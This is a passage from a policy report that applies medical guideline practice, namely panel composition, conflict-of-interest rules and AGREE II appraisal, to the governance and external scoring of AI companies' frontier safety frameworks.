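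Engineers at the leading companies know things nobody else does, such as which safeguards failed in internal tests and how much it would cost to fix them. Eccles and colleagues make the same point about medical researchers with conflicts of interest, who may understand a study's design better than anyone and be difficult to replace. A panel without such people could recommend something impossible, or miss a cheap improvement that any engineer at the company would have suggested. Companies might also resist rules that their own staff had no say in, and few of them currently adopt AI standards.

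The argument against giving these engineers a vote is that knowing how a safeguard works is different from deciding how much risk the public should accept. An engineer who has spent two years on a safeguard may overrate it, as specialists often overrate the procedures they perform. Choosing an engineer from a rival company would not solve the problem, because the rival could gain from a rule that delayed a competitor. If engineers from the largest developers voted together on rules for the whole industry, smaller developers could raise the same antitrust complaint that the IDSA faced.

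Medicine's rules allow a panel to include or exclude people with conflicts of interest. The Institute of Medicine prefers members without conflicts but accepts a minority with them when the panel could not otherwise do its work. Johnson and Stricker quote stricter advice that the Institute gave in 2009, which would limit such members to about 25–30% of the panel and bar them from drafting or deciding specific recommendations. WHO lets consultants present evidence and observers answer the chair's questions, but neither group helps formulate the recommendations. For WHO's avian influenza guideline, methodologists without conflicts prepared the evidence summaries, chaired the committee and wrote the first draft.

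WHO's approach seems better for a panel that judges one company's framework. Engineers can explain a test or correct a mistake without voting, so the panel loses little by not giving them a vote, as long as they are present when it discusses the evidence. For rules that cover the whole industry, the case for giving engineers a minority of the votes is stronger, because no single company would be judging itself.

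However, a company without a vote has less reason to volunteer unflattering data, so the panel would depend even more on a right to see that data. Former employees and engineers at government testing institutes could vote and could supply some of the missing knowledge, though former employees' knowledge of a company's models goes out of date quickly.

### A panel for one framework

The following panel is an example devised for this report. It would recommend which safeguards OpenAI should have in place before releasing a model that reaches the High threshold for biological and chemical threats.

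| Voting members | Number | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Chair with experience of running panels and no stake in an AI company | 1 | Makes sure that everyone gets a hearing |
| Methodologists | 2 | Check the ratings of the evidence |
| Biologists, chemists and weapons specialists | 3 | Judge what a novice could do with a model's help |
| Engineers who build or attack safeguards but work for no developer | 3 | Judge whether the safeguards would hold |
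| Medical researchers who use such models | 2 | Know what research strict safeguards would block |
| Public health official | 1 | Knows how well a city could cope with an attack |
| Members of the public, with training | 2 | Help decide how much risk is acceptable |

That makes 14 people, within WHO's usual range of 10 to 20. An outside body would choose the members from open applications and publish its reasons for rejecting applicants. Applicants would state their views on the danger in advance, and the panel would need at least two members who thought companies exaggerated it and at least two who thought companies underestimated it. OpenAI's engineers would present evidence, answer questions and submit written corrections of factual errors, then leave before the vote.

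The Lyme panel broadcast its hearing live, but an AI safety panel would need closed sessions to discuss how someone might get past the safeguards and what a weapon would require. Some members might also need security clearance, which would shrink the pool of candidates and make it harder to find critics. The panel could still publish its ratings, its votes and a summary of each dissent.

If the members could not reach consensus, a recommendation would need ten of the 14 votes, just over two-thirds. The panel would also have to decide beforehand what happens when a vote falls short. Suppose nine members thought a new, lighter safeguard was adequate and five did not. OpenAI would have to keep the existing, stricter safeguard if replacing it required ten votes, but the nine members could remove it if keeping it required ten.

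## Managing conflicts of interest

Requiring ten votes out of 14 would achieve little if several voters owned shares in OpenAI. A conflict of interest is a secondary interest, financial or intellectual, that could unduly influence a person's judgment. Besides owning shares, a panel member might hope for a job at the company or have invented the safeguard under review. Such members can be honest and still be biased, and others may notice the bias before they do. *Conflict of Interest in Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Norris, Holmer and colleagues, 2011) describes a survey in which 7% of guideline authors thought their own ties to industry had influenced their conclusions, while 19% thought such ties had influenced their colleagues.

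### From disclosure to exclusion

Medicine's rules on conflicts of interest range from asking members to declare their interests to refusing industry money. Two of the main statements of these rules are the Institute of Medicine's 2011 standards and *Guidelines International Network* (2015), which sets out nine principles from the worldwide association of that name. Campsall, Colizza and colleagues (2016), in *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines*, asked medical organizations which rules they had. The table lists the rules roughly from mildest to strictest and gives the answers of the 60 organizations that described their procedures.

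| Rule | What it requires | Organizations that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Members declare their interests | 98% for financial interests, 73% for intellectual ones |
| Divestment | Members sell investments in companies the guideline could affect | Not in the survey |
| Recusal | Members with a conflict do not discuss, draft or vote on the recommendation concerned | 60% |
| Independent chair | The chair has no conflicts | 65% |
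| Conflicted minority | Most members have no conflicts | 68% |
| No industry funding | Companies do not pay directly for the guideline | 78% |

The Institute of Medicine asks candidates for a panel to declare current and planned activities, including unpaid ones, and asks each member to explain how an interest could affect particular recommendations. The Network's principles also call for a standard form, publication of the answers and an update at every meeting. Declaring planned activities would matter a great deal on an AI panel, because it would cover someone negotiating a job with a developer.

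Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove the bias. A doctor who reads that six panelists took money from a drug's manufacturer has reason to be suspicious but cannot tell how far to discount the advice. Divestment removes the interest itself. Under the Institute's standard, members give up investments that they or their families hold in affected companies and stop doing marketing or advisory work for those companies.

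The two sets of rules differ on voting. The Institute accepts a minority of members with conflicts. The Network would let such members discuss a topic, but would bar anyone with a direct financial conflict from deciding the direction or strength of a recommendation. Both want a chair without conflicts. If that is impossible, the Network wants a co-chair without conflicts to lead the panel.

Bans on industry funding for guidelines leave a large gap, because a company can still fund the organization that writes them. Campsall and colleagues looked at 95 organizations and found that 63% received money from drug or device companies. Only four of the 290 guidelines these organizations produced disclosed the organization's financial ties.

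Any of these rules must also define which companies count. At NICE, the British guideline agency, a member who is personally paid by the maker of a product under review must withdraw from the discussion, but a member paid by another company in the same industry can normally stay. On an AI panel, that distinction would let someone with Google shares vote on OpenAI's safeguards, even though the two companies are rivals. The panel would do better to treat a stake in any frontier developer as a direct conflict.

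### How well people follow the rules

Most studies of conflicts of interest rely on what authors choose to declare. In *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines*, Bindslev, Schroll and colleagues (2013) could check public records instead, because Danish doctors need official permission to work for a drug company and the authorities publish their names. The researchers checked the 254 doctors who wrote 45 Danish guidelines on drug treatment and found that 135 (53%) had ties to drug companies within the previous three years. Only one guideline carried a conflict-of-interest statement. It covered three of its four authors, and all three had conflicts.

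The Danish figure includes ties to companies whose drugs were unrelated to the guideline, although specialists usually work with companies in their own field. The near-total lack of disclosure may also be unusual, since none of the medical societies' instruction manuals had a policy on conflicts. But high rates of industry ties are common elsewhere. *Financial Conflicts of Interest Among the Authors of the Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Murayama, 2023) found that drug companies had paid all 27 authors of Japan's 2020 rheumatoid arthritis guideline, about $3.7 million in total over five years. *Evaluation of Financial Conflicts of Interest and Quality of Evidence* found that 13 of 25 authors of the American Diabetes Association's 2021 guideline had financial conflicts over three years. One had not declared a research payment of more than $10,000.

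Organizations that have a conflict-of-interest rule may not follow it. In the survey by Campsall and colleagues, 41 organizations said that most members of a guideline committee must be free of conflicts, but 25 of them had published a guideline in which most committee members disclosed financial ties to industry. Some may have adopted the rule later, since the guidelines date from 2012 and the survey began in December 2013. Others may not have counted every tie as a conflict. But only 15 of the 60 organizations surveyed had a procedure for dealing with violations, so members who broke a rule often faced little risk of consequences.

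Some governments are stricter. French law bars people with conflicts from working on health guidelines, and someone who hides a relevant interest can face up to five years in prison.

### Do conflicts change the advice?

Researchers have had trouble showing that guideline panelists who take a company's money tend to favor its products, although this seems obvious. Norris and colleagues reviewed the field in 2011 and found 12 studies, nearly all about how common conflicts were. The only evidence on the effects of conflicts came from case studies in which a recommendation suited an author's financial interests.

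Two years later, the same team tested the idea directly in *Conflicts of Interest among Authors of Clinical Practice Guidelines for Glycemic Control* (Norris, Holmer and colleagues, 2013), which examined 13 guidelines on type 2 diabetes. On average, 44% of a guideline's authors had financial conflicts, and in one American guideline 94% did. The researchers found no significant relationship between authors' interests and the drugs they recommended. However, the sample was small, and a drug counted as recommended if the guideline considered it suitable for any group of patients, however restricted. The test therefore could not distinguish strong support for a drug from bare acceptance.

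The best summary is a systematic review by Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020), *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*. It pooled four studies covering 86 guidelines and found that guidelines with financial conflicts were 1.26 times as likely to favor a drug or device as those without (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.69). The interval includes 1, so conflicts may have no effect. If 50 out of 100 guidelines without conflicts recommended a drug, the estimate implies that 63 out of 100 with conflicts would, though the true number could be from about 47 to 85.

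Nejstgaard and colleagues also combined guidelines with advisory committee reports, opinion pieces and narrative reviews. The estimate was again 1.26, but with many more documents the interval narrowed to 1.09–1.44, which does exclude the possibility of no effect. However, they decided on this analysis after the fact, and most of the documents in it were not guidelines. Also, 15 of the 21 studies in the review compared documents that could have differed in other ways, such as by covering different drugs for different patients.

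This evidence is weak by GRADE's standards, probably very low certainty, because the studies were observational and the confidence interval for guidelines is wide. Lima and colleagues, who tell doctors to check every guideline for conflicts, concede that nobody knows how much conflicts influence recommendations. Cochrane, which specializes in systematic reviews, summarizes the same review in *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines* and suggests using guidelines by authors without financial conflicts where possible. That advice is reasonable even on weak evidence, because a doctor choosing between two guidelines loses little by following it.

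There is some evidence that rules on conflicts help. Campsall and colleagues found that for each additional rule in an organization's policy, its guidelines contained 9% fewer recommendations for patented products and 32% more against them. This is consistent with the rules reducing bias, but organizations with many rules may simply be more cautious about new drugs. The study also could not show whether the extra caution was good for patients.

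### When the interest is an idea

An intellectual conflict arises when someone's academic work could make them too attached to a point of view. A researcher who has spent ten years developing a treatment may want it to succeed more than a colleague who once accepted a speaking fee does. The evidence on intellectual conflicts is even weaker. Nejstgaard and colleagues found one relevant study, of 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening. Guidelines with radiologists among their authors were 2.1 times as likely to recommend routine screening, but the confidence interval (0.92 to 4.77) is compatible with no difference. Radiologists also earn money from screening, so the study does not separate the effect of their views from that of their income.

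The American College of Chest Physicians tried to control both financial and intellectual conflicts in the ninth edition of its guideline on preventing and treating blood clots. A methodologist with no conflicts led each of the 14 chapters. Specialists with conflicts could help prepare and interpret the evidence, but they were supposed to stay out of the final discussion and the vote. A grant, study or commentary that bore directly on a recommendation counted as much as money from a manufacturer. In *Considering intellectual, in addition to financial, conflicts of interest proved important*, Akl, El-Hachem and colleagues (2014) found that for 63 of 431 recommendations, at least one panelist had an intellectual conflict serious enough to bar them from voting but no financial conflict that serious.

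In *Clinical Practice Guidelines*, Neumann (2014) and some of the policy's designers examined how it had worked. The share of strong recommendations fell from 64% in the previous edition to 33%. Some participants attributed the drop partly to the policy, but the panels had also applied GRADE more strictly, and the study could not separate the two causes.

The rule on voting worked badly. Panelists from all the chapters met to settle nine questions that individual panels had failed to agree on, and they voted electronically and anonymously. The organizers repeatedly told people with conflicts to abstain. Neumann and colleagues later compared a survey of the participants with their disclosures and publications. On one question, all 14 people with conflicts abstained. On seven others, the share of people with conflicts who abstained ranged from one in 19 to one in three. On two of these questions,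 votes from people who should have abstained could have changed the result.

An AI panel could avoid this fairly easily by giving voting devices only to those entitled to vote on each question. Publishing everyone's vote would also discourage cheating, but a junior engineer might then hesitate to vote against a likely future employer.

In interviews, the methodologists liked the policy much more than the specialists did. Six of the ten leading specialists had come to view it more favorably by the end, but four remained skeptical, and one called the idea of intellectual conflict "just crap". Some specialists pointed out that methodologists have intellectual interests too, since their careers may depend on GRADE. That is a fair point, and Neumann and two coauthors of the interview study declared this interest themselves. But even the skeptics valued having a methodologist without conflicts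 on each chapter. Neumann concluded that the methodologists' leading role may have influenced the recommendations more than the restrictions on everyone else did.

### Who declares an interest in AI policy?

Disclosure has already caused a dispute in AI policy. In 2024, 17 researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues reported that five of the 17 had for-profit affiliations that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had cofounded companies including World Labs, Databricks and Together AI. Regulation could affect all these companies.

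The article at first had no disclaimer. An update in October 2024 added that several authors had "unlisted affiliations" and were giving their personal views, but it did not name them or the companies involved. Casper and colleagues considered this a breach of normal research disclosure standards. Other AI researchers might well have recognized the names, but a legislator could easily have taken the article for the view of 17 university academics.

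The criticism is justified. Companies that face regulation can benefit when governments wait for more evidence, so readers needed to know about the five authors' ties in order to judge the advice. The fault would have been easy to fix. It does not show that the five authors' interests shaped the argument, since 12 other people signed it too.

The fuller *Science* article of July 2025 disclosed much more. Its acknowledgments list outside interests for ten of the 20 authors, and eight of the ten had ties to technology companies. These included a part-time job at Meta, consulting for NVIDIA, a seat on the board of Inflection AI and the role of executive chairman at both Databricks and Anyscale. The article also cites the paper by Casper and colleagues.

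A guideline panel would still have asked for more disclosure. The list includes three of the five people Casper and colleagues had named, while the other two appear only under their academic employers. Their company ties may have ended by then, but medical rules usually also cover the recent past. NICE counts payments from the previous 12 months, and the Danish study covered the previous three years. The list also doesn't explain how each interest could affect the article's proposals, as the Institute of Medicine would require of panel members.

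Much less is public about the money behind AI safety rules in general. Casper and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found a large majority of computer science faculty had at some point worked for a big technology company or received funding or awards from one. That study did not look at people who write safety rules, and a student award from years ago is a much weaker tie than a current salary. AI appears to have no equivalent of the Danish register where anyone could look up who holds shares in a developer or recently left one for a government job, so a panel would have to ask its candidates and mostly trust their answers.

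Panel members should also disclose their employers' interests. Lima and colleagues describe a classification that includes institutional interests, such as the extra business a hospital gets when a guideline recommends its services. An organization that tests AI models would gain work if a panel required more testing. A safety nonprofit might depend on donors who own shares in a developer or who expect the nonprofit to warn of disaster. These interests can push advice toward stricter or looser requirements, but they do not by themselves make it wrong.

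Intellectual conflicts are harder to handle because nearly everyone who knows the subject has published an opinion on it. NICE's definition of these conflicts includes a clear public statement that others could reasonably see as prejudging the evidence. An AI panel that excluded everyone who had made such a statement about the dangers of AI would lose Casper, Narayanan, and most of the other people whose arguments it needed to understand.

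The chest physicians' rule is more useful here because it ties each conflict to a specific recommendation. The Anthropic researchers who developed training on reasons should not vote on whether to require it, but that work would not bar them from voting on incident reporting. Balancing the panel's membership is a better way to handle general opinions about the danger of AI.

### When every author works for the company

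A company's safety framework fails several of these rules regardless of its content. All its authors depend on the company for their salaries, and many probably own its shares, so authors with conflicts of interest cannot be a minority. The company also pays for the whole project. Disclosing that the authors are employees would tell readers nothing new.

Some of the rules could still help if a company applied them to differences among its own staff. The following suggestions are this report's own.

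Disclosure is most useful when it covers what readers cannot guess. A company could name the people who wrote the framework and those who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It could also state whether their bonuses depend on revenue or release dates, and roughly how much of their pay comes in shares. Publishing exact sums would invade their privacy for little benefit.

**A company could change how it pays a few people.** Complete divestment is unrealistic, since employees may be unable to sell shares in a private company. But the company could pay cash instead of shares to the few staff who assess models for dangerous capabilities, and give them no bonus for a launch. It might have to offer very high salaries, because shares in a fast-growing AI company can be worth more than any normal salary. These employees would still report to a boss who wanted to release the model.

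**A safety framework could keep people from judging their own work.** The head of the team that built a model could present the evidence and leave before the safety committee decides. The same rule could cover changes to the framework. When Anthropic missed its deadline for evaluations and then doubled the interval between them, someone not responsible for the missed deadline could have judged whether the reason for the change was good enough.

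The experience of the chest physicians suggests that having outsiders rate the evidence would do the most good. Methodologists from outside the company would summarize and rate the evidence, and the company would publish their summary and ratings unchanged, except for removing dangerous details. Its executives would still decide whether to release the model, but if they did so despite a "very low" rating for the evidence on its safeguards, they would have to explain why in public.

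The outside methodologists would have a conflict of interest if they depended on the company for future work, a problem that also affects auditors. A company could reduce this conflict by fixing the fee in advance and letting another body choose the methodologists. The Network's last principle is to have an oversight committee that makes and enforces the rules on conflicts. At an AI company, this committee should be independent of management, because the chief executive has one of the largest conflicts.

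These measures would make a framework more believable, but it would still be a company's account of its own conduct. An independent panel could instead write the rules meant to bind the whole industry, such as Google DeepMind's recommended security levels, and apply the medical conflict-of-interest rules in full.

### Do strict rules exclude the best people?

Critics object that the people with conflicts are often the ones who understand the subject. *Managing Conflicts of Interest* (Graham, Alderson and Stokes, 2015) interviewed 14 people who chaired NICE guideline groups or held senior posts at the centers that produced the guidelines. The interviewees generally admired NICE's policy but found it hard to apply. One senior staff member said "the people who know the most about it have the most conflicts". In fields with many new drugs, nearly every specialist had worked with a manufacturer,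 so the staff had to decide which conflicts they could tolerate.

Sending members with conflicts out of the room also caused problems. One chair wanted advice from two experts on a question, but both had conflicts and had to leave. A guideline often covers a whole course of treatment, in which one decision affects the next, so a member who misses part of the discussion may struggle to follow the rest. An AI panel would have the same difficulty, because the right level of security for a model depends partly on how well its other safeguards work.

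The staff also could not be sure that they were excluding the right people. They had to take members' declarations on trust, and many doctors who almost certainly had something to declare wrote "none" on their forms. One applicant funded by many companies thought that having so many interests meant having no conflict. An AI researcher with grants from several developers might make the same argument. The argument has some merit when a panel is comparing those developers with each other, but none when the panel is deciding whether to regulate them all.

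NICE's staff had found ways around some of these problems. They offered some candidates for chair ordinary membership instead, because a member can leave the room with less disruption than a chair. They also arranged agendas so that people with conflicts could miss a whole session. Some chairs gave up paid industry work while they served. But Graham and colleagues interviewed only people who ran the system, and two of the three researchers had worked on NICE guidelines. They did not interview the experts whom the policy had excluded, or check whether the guidelines suffered without them.

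Bindslev and colleagues reject the objection. They argue that doctors learn nothing of academic value by joining a company's advisory board or giving its sales talks, and can decline to do either. Many experts have no such ties, and panels can give more seats to methodologists, who rarely have them. A panel can also question specialists as witnesses, as a judge hears from engineers before deciding a dispute over a building.

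The last of these arguments applies to AI, but the first applies only partly. A heart specialist can learn a great deal about a drug by prescribing it, without working for the manufacturer. Engineers usually learn how an unreleased model behaved by working for its developer, so the conflict and the knowledge come from the same job. Strict rules would therefore exclude more expertise from an AI panel than from a medical one, unless developers had to give independent experts access.

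Financial conflicts may also be larger in AI than in medicine. A doctor who gives a few paid talks has much less at stake than an employee whose savings are mostly in one company's shares. This is a reason to expect more bias, though nobody appears to have measured it.

A panel could test whether it is too strict to bar engineers from voting on their own company's models. The medical studies had to compare guidelines that differed in many ways besides their authors' conflicts, but AI researchers could run a randomized experiment. They would take safety test reports that few people had seen, remove details that identified the developer, and ask engineers from several companies to rate the evidence. They would tell a random half of the engineers that the model came from their own employer and the other half that it came from a rival, then explain the experiment fully afterwards. If engineers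 were clearly more lenient when they thought the model was their own company's, the panel would have good evidence for barring them from the vote. Similar ratings from both groups would weaken the case for excluding them, although engineers might still behave differently when a real release and the value of their own shares depended on the result.

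## Scoring safety frameworks from outside

Most readers of a guideline or a safety framework have only the finished document and whatever its authors disclosed about their methods and interests. In medicine, outsiders use that material to score guidelines with AGREE II, the instrument that Sinclair and colleagues used to measure WHO's reforms. Since 2024, AI policy researchers have built similar schemes for frontier safety frameworks.

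### How AGREE II works

An international group of guideline developers and researchers published the first AGREE instrument in 2003 and a revised version in 2009. A 2013 review found 40 appraisal tools, but *Guideline appraisal with AGREE II* describes AGREE as the most commonly used and most comprehensively validated. Makarski and Brouwers (2014), in *The AGREE Enterprise*, counted 33 translations of the two versions.

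Each appraiser reads the guideline and rates 23 statements about it from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statements fall into six domains. The table uses the domain numbering from *A critical appraisal of the quality of head and neck cancer imaging*.

| Domain | Items | What appraisers look for |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and purpose | 1–3 | A clear objective, clear questions and a defined population |
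| Stakeholder involvement | 4–6 | The relevant professions on the panel, patients' views and defined users |
| Rigor of development | 7–14 | A systematic search, a link from evidence to recommendations, outside review and a plan for updates |
| Clarity of presentation | 15–17 | Specific recommendations that readers can find easily |
| Applicability | 18–21 | Advice on obstacles, costs and how to monitor use |
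| Editorial independence | 22–23 | Content free of the funder's influence, and declared interests |

Usually two to four appraisers score a guideline separately. Their ratings for each domain then go into a formula:

domain score = (points obtained − minimum possible) / (maximum possible − minimum possible)

Suppose four appraisers score editorial independence, which has two items. The lowest possible total is 1 × 2 × 4 = 8 points, and the highest is 7 × 2 × 4 = 56. If they give 20 points altogether, the score is (20 − 8) / (56 − 8) = 12/48, or 25%. The formula subtracts the minimum because a guideline that never mentions funding or competing interests still gets a 1 for each item. Without the subtraction, that guideline would score 8/56, or 14%.

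The percentage doesn't show how closely the appraisers agreed. Four people who each gave 5 points would total 20, but so would two who gave the minimum of 2 and two who gave 8. Many teams therefore report an intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. In *A systematic review of recommendations on screening strategies for breast cancer*, agreement among four reviewers ranged from 0.69 to 0.98 across guidelines.

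Appraisers also rate the guideline's overall quality and state whether they would recommend using it. AGREE II has no official pass mark, so research teams set their own. *Guidelines for treating child and adolescent obesity* required at least 60% for rigor and for two other domains. *Comparison of national and international sedentary behaviour and physical activity guidelines* called a guideline average if any three or four domains scored above 60%. A guideline with 20% for rigor and 70% in four other domains would fail the first test but count as average under the second.

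### AI guidelines in medicine

*Guidelines and Standard Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Shiferaw, Roloff and colleagues, 2024) applied AGREE II to nine guidelines for reporting research on medical AI, which are checklists of what a paper should include. CONSORT-AI, for example, adds 14 items about AI to an older checklist for clinical trials.

The four appraisers gave their highest scores for editorial independence (75% to 98%) and for scope and purpose (68% to 93%). WHO's older guidelines had averaged only 20.9% for editorial independence. This difference may be because medical journals usually require authors to declare their funding and interests. Scores for rigor were more mixed. Only four of the nine guidelines scored above 70%, and most were not based on a systematic review of earlier work. The lowest score in any domain was 26%, for applicability.

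DECIDE-AI, a guideline for early clinical tests of AI systems, scored highest for both rigor (79.2%) and stakeholder involvement (90.3%). SPIRIT-AI, for trial protocols, scored 76% for rigor, and CONSORT-AI scored 75.5%. The gap between those two is one point on a 192-point scale, too small to show a difference in quality. Agreement among the appraisers ranged from 0.62 to 0.92.

Shiferaw and colleagues had to adapt AGREE II because two of its 23 items apply only to clinical practice. They set both items to a median value for every appraiser to remove them from the comparison. One of them covers whether the developers considered health benefits, side effects and risks. Anyone adapting AGREE II for frontier AI would do better to rewrite that item, because developers writing a safety framework also have to weigh the benefits of releasing a model against the harm it might do.

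Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues reviewed 19 frameworks for governing AI in hospitals and health systems in *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* (2026). These documents have more in common with company safety frameworks. The team used a modified form of AGREE-HS, a related instrument for guidance on health systems, which has five items instead of 23. Two reviewers scored each framework from 1 to 7 on every item and settled disagreements by discussion. The medians below come from their published scores.

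| Item | What it covers | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Whether the framework explains the problem and why it matters | 5 | 2–7 |
| Participants | Who took part, and their conflicts of interest | 5 | 2–7 |
| Methods | How the developers reviewed evidence and agreed on the content | 3 | 1–7 |
| Recommendations | Whether they are clear, feasible and fair | 4 | 1–6 |
| Implementability | Obstacles, resources and whether the framework can last | 2 | 1–6 |

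As with the reporting guidelines, the developers explained their purpose better than how anyone would put the document into practice.

Alami and colleagues also combined the five items into an overall percentage and labeled roughly the top third "high quality". A Canadian framework by Arnaout and colleagues received that label with 53%, although it scored only 2 for methods and 1 for implementability. Full marks for topic and participants offset those low scores. This is a good reason to keep domain scores separate, as appraisers using AGREE II are supposed to do.

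Because the review prints every item score, readers can also check its arithmetic. Two of the 19 overall scores do not match the review's formula. The review lists one framework at 31% when the score should be 13%, and another at 67% when it should be 63%. Neither correction changes a framework's label.

Nobody appears to have published AGREE II scores for a frontier safety framework. Company frameworks would probably score fairly well on scope and badly on rigor. They would score close to 0% on editorial independence, since the company that pays for the document also writes it. Because every company would get nearly the same score on independence, that domain would help little in comparing them. AGREE II also has no items on capability thresholds or the security of model weights. AI researchers have written their own criteria instead.

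### Three schemes for frontier frameworks

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed seven criteria for grading frameworks when only four companies had published one. Credibility and robustness concern whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it. Feasibility, compliance and empowerment concern whether the company will follow it. Transparency and external scrutiny concern whether outsiders can check. The rubric divides these criteria into 21 more specific indicators, such as whether the framework has safety margins and whether the staff who carry it out are free from interference by the product team.

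Credibility is the criterion closest to GRADE. A grader judges whether each measure has a plausible causal path to reducing risk, whether empirical evidence supports it, and whether experts agree. Alaga and colleagues treat expert agreement as weaker than empirical evidence, as a guideline panel would. AGREE II has no equivalent criterion because its appraisers judge how the panel handled the evidence, not whether the panel was right.

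The rubric's weakness is its scale, which runs from A to F. A framework gets a C if its level of effort is "just short of commensurate with the stakes" and a D if it is "not commensurate with the stakes". Two careful graders could easily disagree about which applies. The paper acknowledges this problem. It grades only five invented frameworks and suggests three ways of grading real ones: a survey of experts, several rounds of the Delphi method, or an audit with access to confidential information.

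The nonprofit SaferAI took a more detailed approach. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) applied 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to the frameworks of 12 companies. For each of the 780 judgments, they published a score, quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. One criterion is whether the company states, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each area. Scores run from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary treatment, and "we will" scores higher than "we may consider".

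| Dimension | Median company | Highest company | Best passages combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The last column gives the score of an imaginary framework that matches the best company on every criterion. Its 75% for governance shows that some companies have written down good arrangements that most of the others lack. Only Anthropic, for example, described an executive risk officer in detail. On some criteria, no company had much worth copying. None scored above 10% for a process to discover unfamiliar kinds of risk, and all scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate.

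Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational and think low scores may be natural in such a young field. The scores also go out of date quickly. The team assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company has since replaced several times.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks. The Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the Index twice a year. In the Summer 2026 edition, one of the six domains, with four of the 37 indicators, is about safety frameworks. Other indicators cover the tests a company has run, harm its products may have caused, and protection for whistleblowers. The Institute's staff collected public evidence on nine companies and sent them a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew, choosing their own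 weights, and the Institute averaged the grades.

Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In the safety frameworks domain, Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud hadn't published frameworks but each got a D−, partly because the reviewers gave them credit for having safety teams. The reviewers complained that companies rarely state thresholds as numbers, and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier promises to pause.

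| | AGREE II | Alaga and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it judges | A guideline and how its developers made it | A framework and whether the company will follow it | The text of a framework | A company's documents and conduct |
| Criteria | 23 items in 6 domains | 7 criteria with 21 indicators | 65 criteria in 4 dimensions | 37 indicators in 6 domains |
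| Graders | Usually 2 to 4, working separately | Outside experts or auditors | 4 SaferAI researchers | 7 outside experts |
| Result | A percentage for each domain | A grade for each criterion | Percentages, combined into one | Grades, averaged into one |
| Agreement among graders | Often reported, such as 0.62–0.92 | None, as nobody graded a real framework | Not reported | Not reported |
| Who appraises the appraisers | Researchers who validate the tool, and any team that rescores a guideline | Nobody yet | Readers, who can check the published reasoning | Nobody, since individual grades are confidential |

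### Who appraises the appraisers?

SaferAI helped G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, write its safety framework. It then scored that framework at 24%, which put G42 in third place, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in footnotes, and G42's score may be fair. But medicine's rules would have barred anyone who helped write the framework from scoring it.

It is also hard to know how much the scores depend on who gave them. One SaferAI researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more reviewed all the scores, and the team discussed them until few disagreements remained. This probably made the scores more consistent from company to company, but it left no second set of scores to compare with the first, so nobody can calculate how well the researchers agreed. A separate team could find out with modest effort by scoring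 three of the same frameworks without seeing the published results, which would take 195 judgments.

Small differences in scoring method can change which company ranks first. SaferAI weights its four dimensions equally, and Anthropic leads OpenAI by 34% to 33%. If governance counted half as much as each of the others, OpenAI would lead by 33% to 32%. The overall score also doesn't show that readers who care mostly about governance should prefer a different company from those who care mostly about risk analysis.

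The Future of Life Institute chose its reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and tried to get a geographic mix. It does not mention seeking a range of opinion about how dangerous AI is. One reviewer, David Krueger, co-wrote *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* with Casper. Another, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. Their views do not make their grades wrong, but a guideline panel would try to balance them with members who think the danger is exaggerated.

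Some indicators also reflect opinions about policy. Companies score higher if they endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could reject that proposal and still test its models carefully. Another indicator gives credit for answering the Institute's own survey.

The two schemes rank the frameworks of the five companies they have in common in the same order, except that Google DeepMind and Meta swap places. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the Institute took its indicators for this domain from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence. The Institute's reviewers decided on the grades themselves, but they worked from much the same material.

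Scoring schemes with different criteria can give very different results. AI Lab Watch, which covers safety research and other practices as well as documents, scored Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5%. SaferAI scored Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 21%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments on modeling risks and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's leaves more to the company's discretion. Both results could be right, since a company can write a good framework and do little safety research.

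The Institute could address some of these doubts by publishing its reviewers' individual grades anonymously. Readers could trust the average more if all seven reviewers gave Anthropic's framework a grade near B− than if the grades ranged from A to D.

### Do high scores go with good advice?

Even perfect agreement among graders would show only that they had read a document the same way. AGREE II does not test the advice itself, so a panel could recommend the right drug or the wrong one whether or not it followed every step.

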